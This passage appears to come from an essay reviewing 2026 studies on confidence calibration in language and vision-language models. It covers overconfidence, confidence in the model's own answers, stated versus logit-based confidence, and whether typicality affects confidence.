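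The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 leading models by the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, so the penalty for a wrong answer was 0.90 at 95% confidence but 0.30 at 55%. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than calibrated random guessing.

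Some of the overconfidence depends on whether an answer is presented as the model's own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models and found that they were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in the same answers presented as a user's. Presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for its confidence improved calibration without retraining. They also found that training a model to follow instructions harms its calibration.

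A model's stated confidence may not track correctness at all. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study, had six leading models guess which text came from a teenager. For five of them, stated confidence either didn't help predict whether the guess was right or tended to be higher when the guess was wrong. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so the number mostly indicated which model had produced it. One unusual task is weak evidence for a general claim, but it is a reason to check stated confidence against accuracy before treating it as a probability.

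A model's internal probabilities can be more informative than the confidence it states. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Gemma 3 12B sorted simple shapes, confidence computed from its logits predicted which answers were correct, even among shapes of similar difficulty. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports the same contrast for two small models given degraded images.

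For vision-language models, stated confidence seems only loosely tied to how the model reached its answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B to rate its confidence in what it saw separately from its confidence in its reasoning. When the researchers varied parts of the written reasoning, the ratings for what it saw barely changed in about 64–73% of cases, and in 70–79% after training meant to improve calibration. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) found that most such models state high confidence in wrong answers about objects, and trained them on altered images so that their stated confidence would depend on what is visible.

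Atypical members probably lead to confident errors in which a model's learned associations override the image. For example, a model might answer that a lioness has a mane because lions do. *VL-Calibration* (2026), the source of the calibration training in the Qwen experiment, sorted confident errors by cause and found some of this kind, though most came from detecting things that weren't in the picture.

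It is still unknown whether models state less confidence when labeling penguins than robins, because these studies vary difficulty, the source of the answer or the reasoning, but not typicality. The results on difficulty don't necessarily apply to typicality, since an atypical member can be easy to label. A photograph of a penguin was hard for a classifier that had seen only songbirds, hawks and ducks, but it is easy for a model trained on much of the web, even though penguins are atypical birds. A fairer test would use subclasses that the model often mislabels and compare its stated confidence for typical and atypical members that it labels with equal accuracy.
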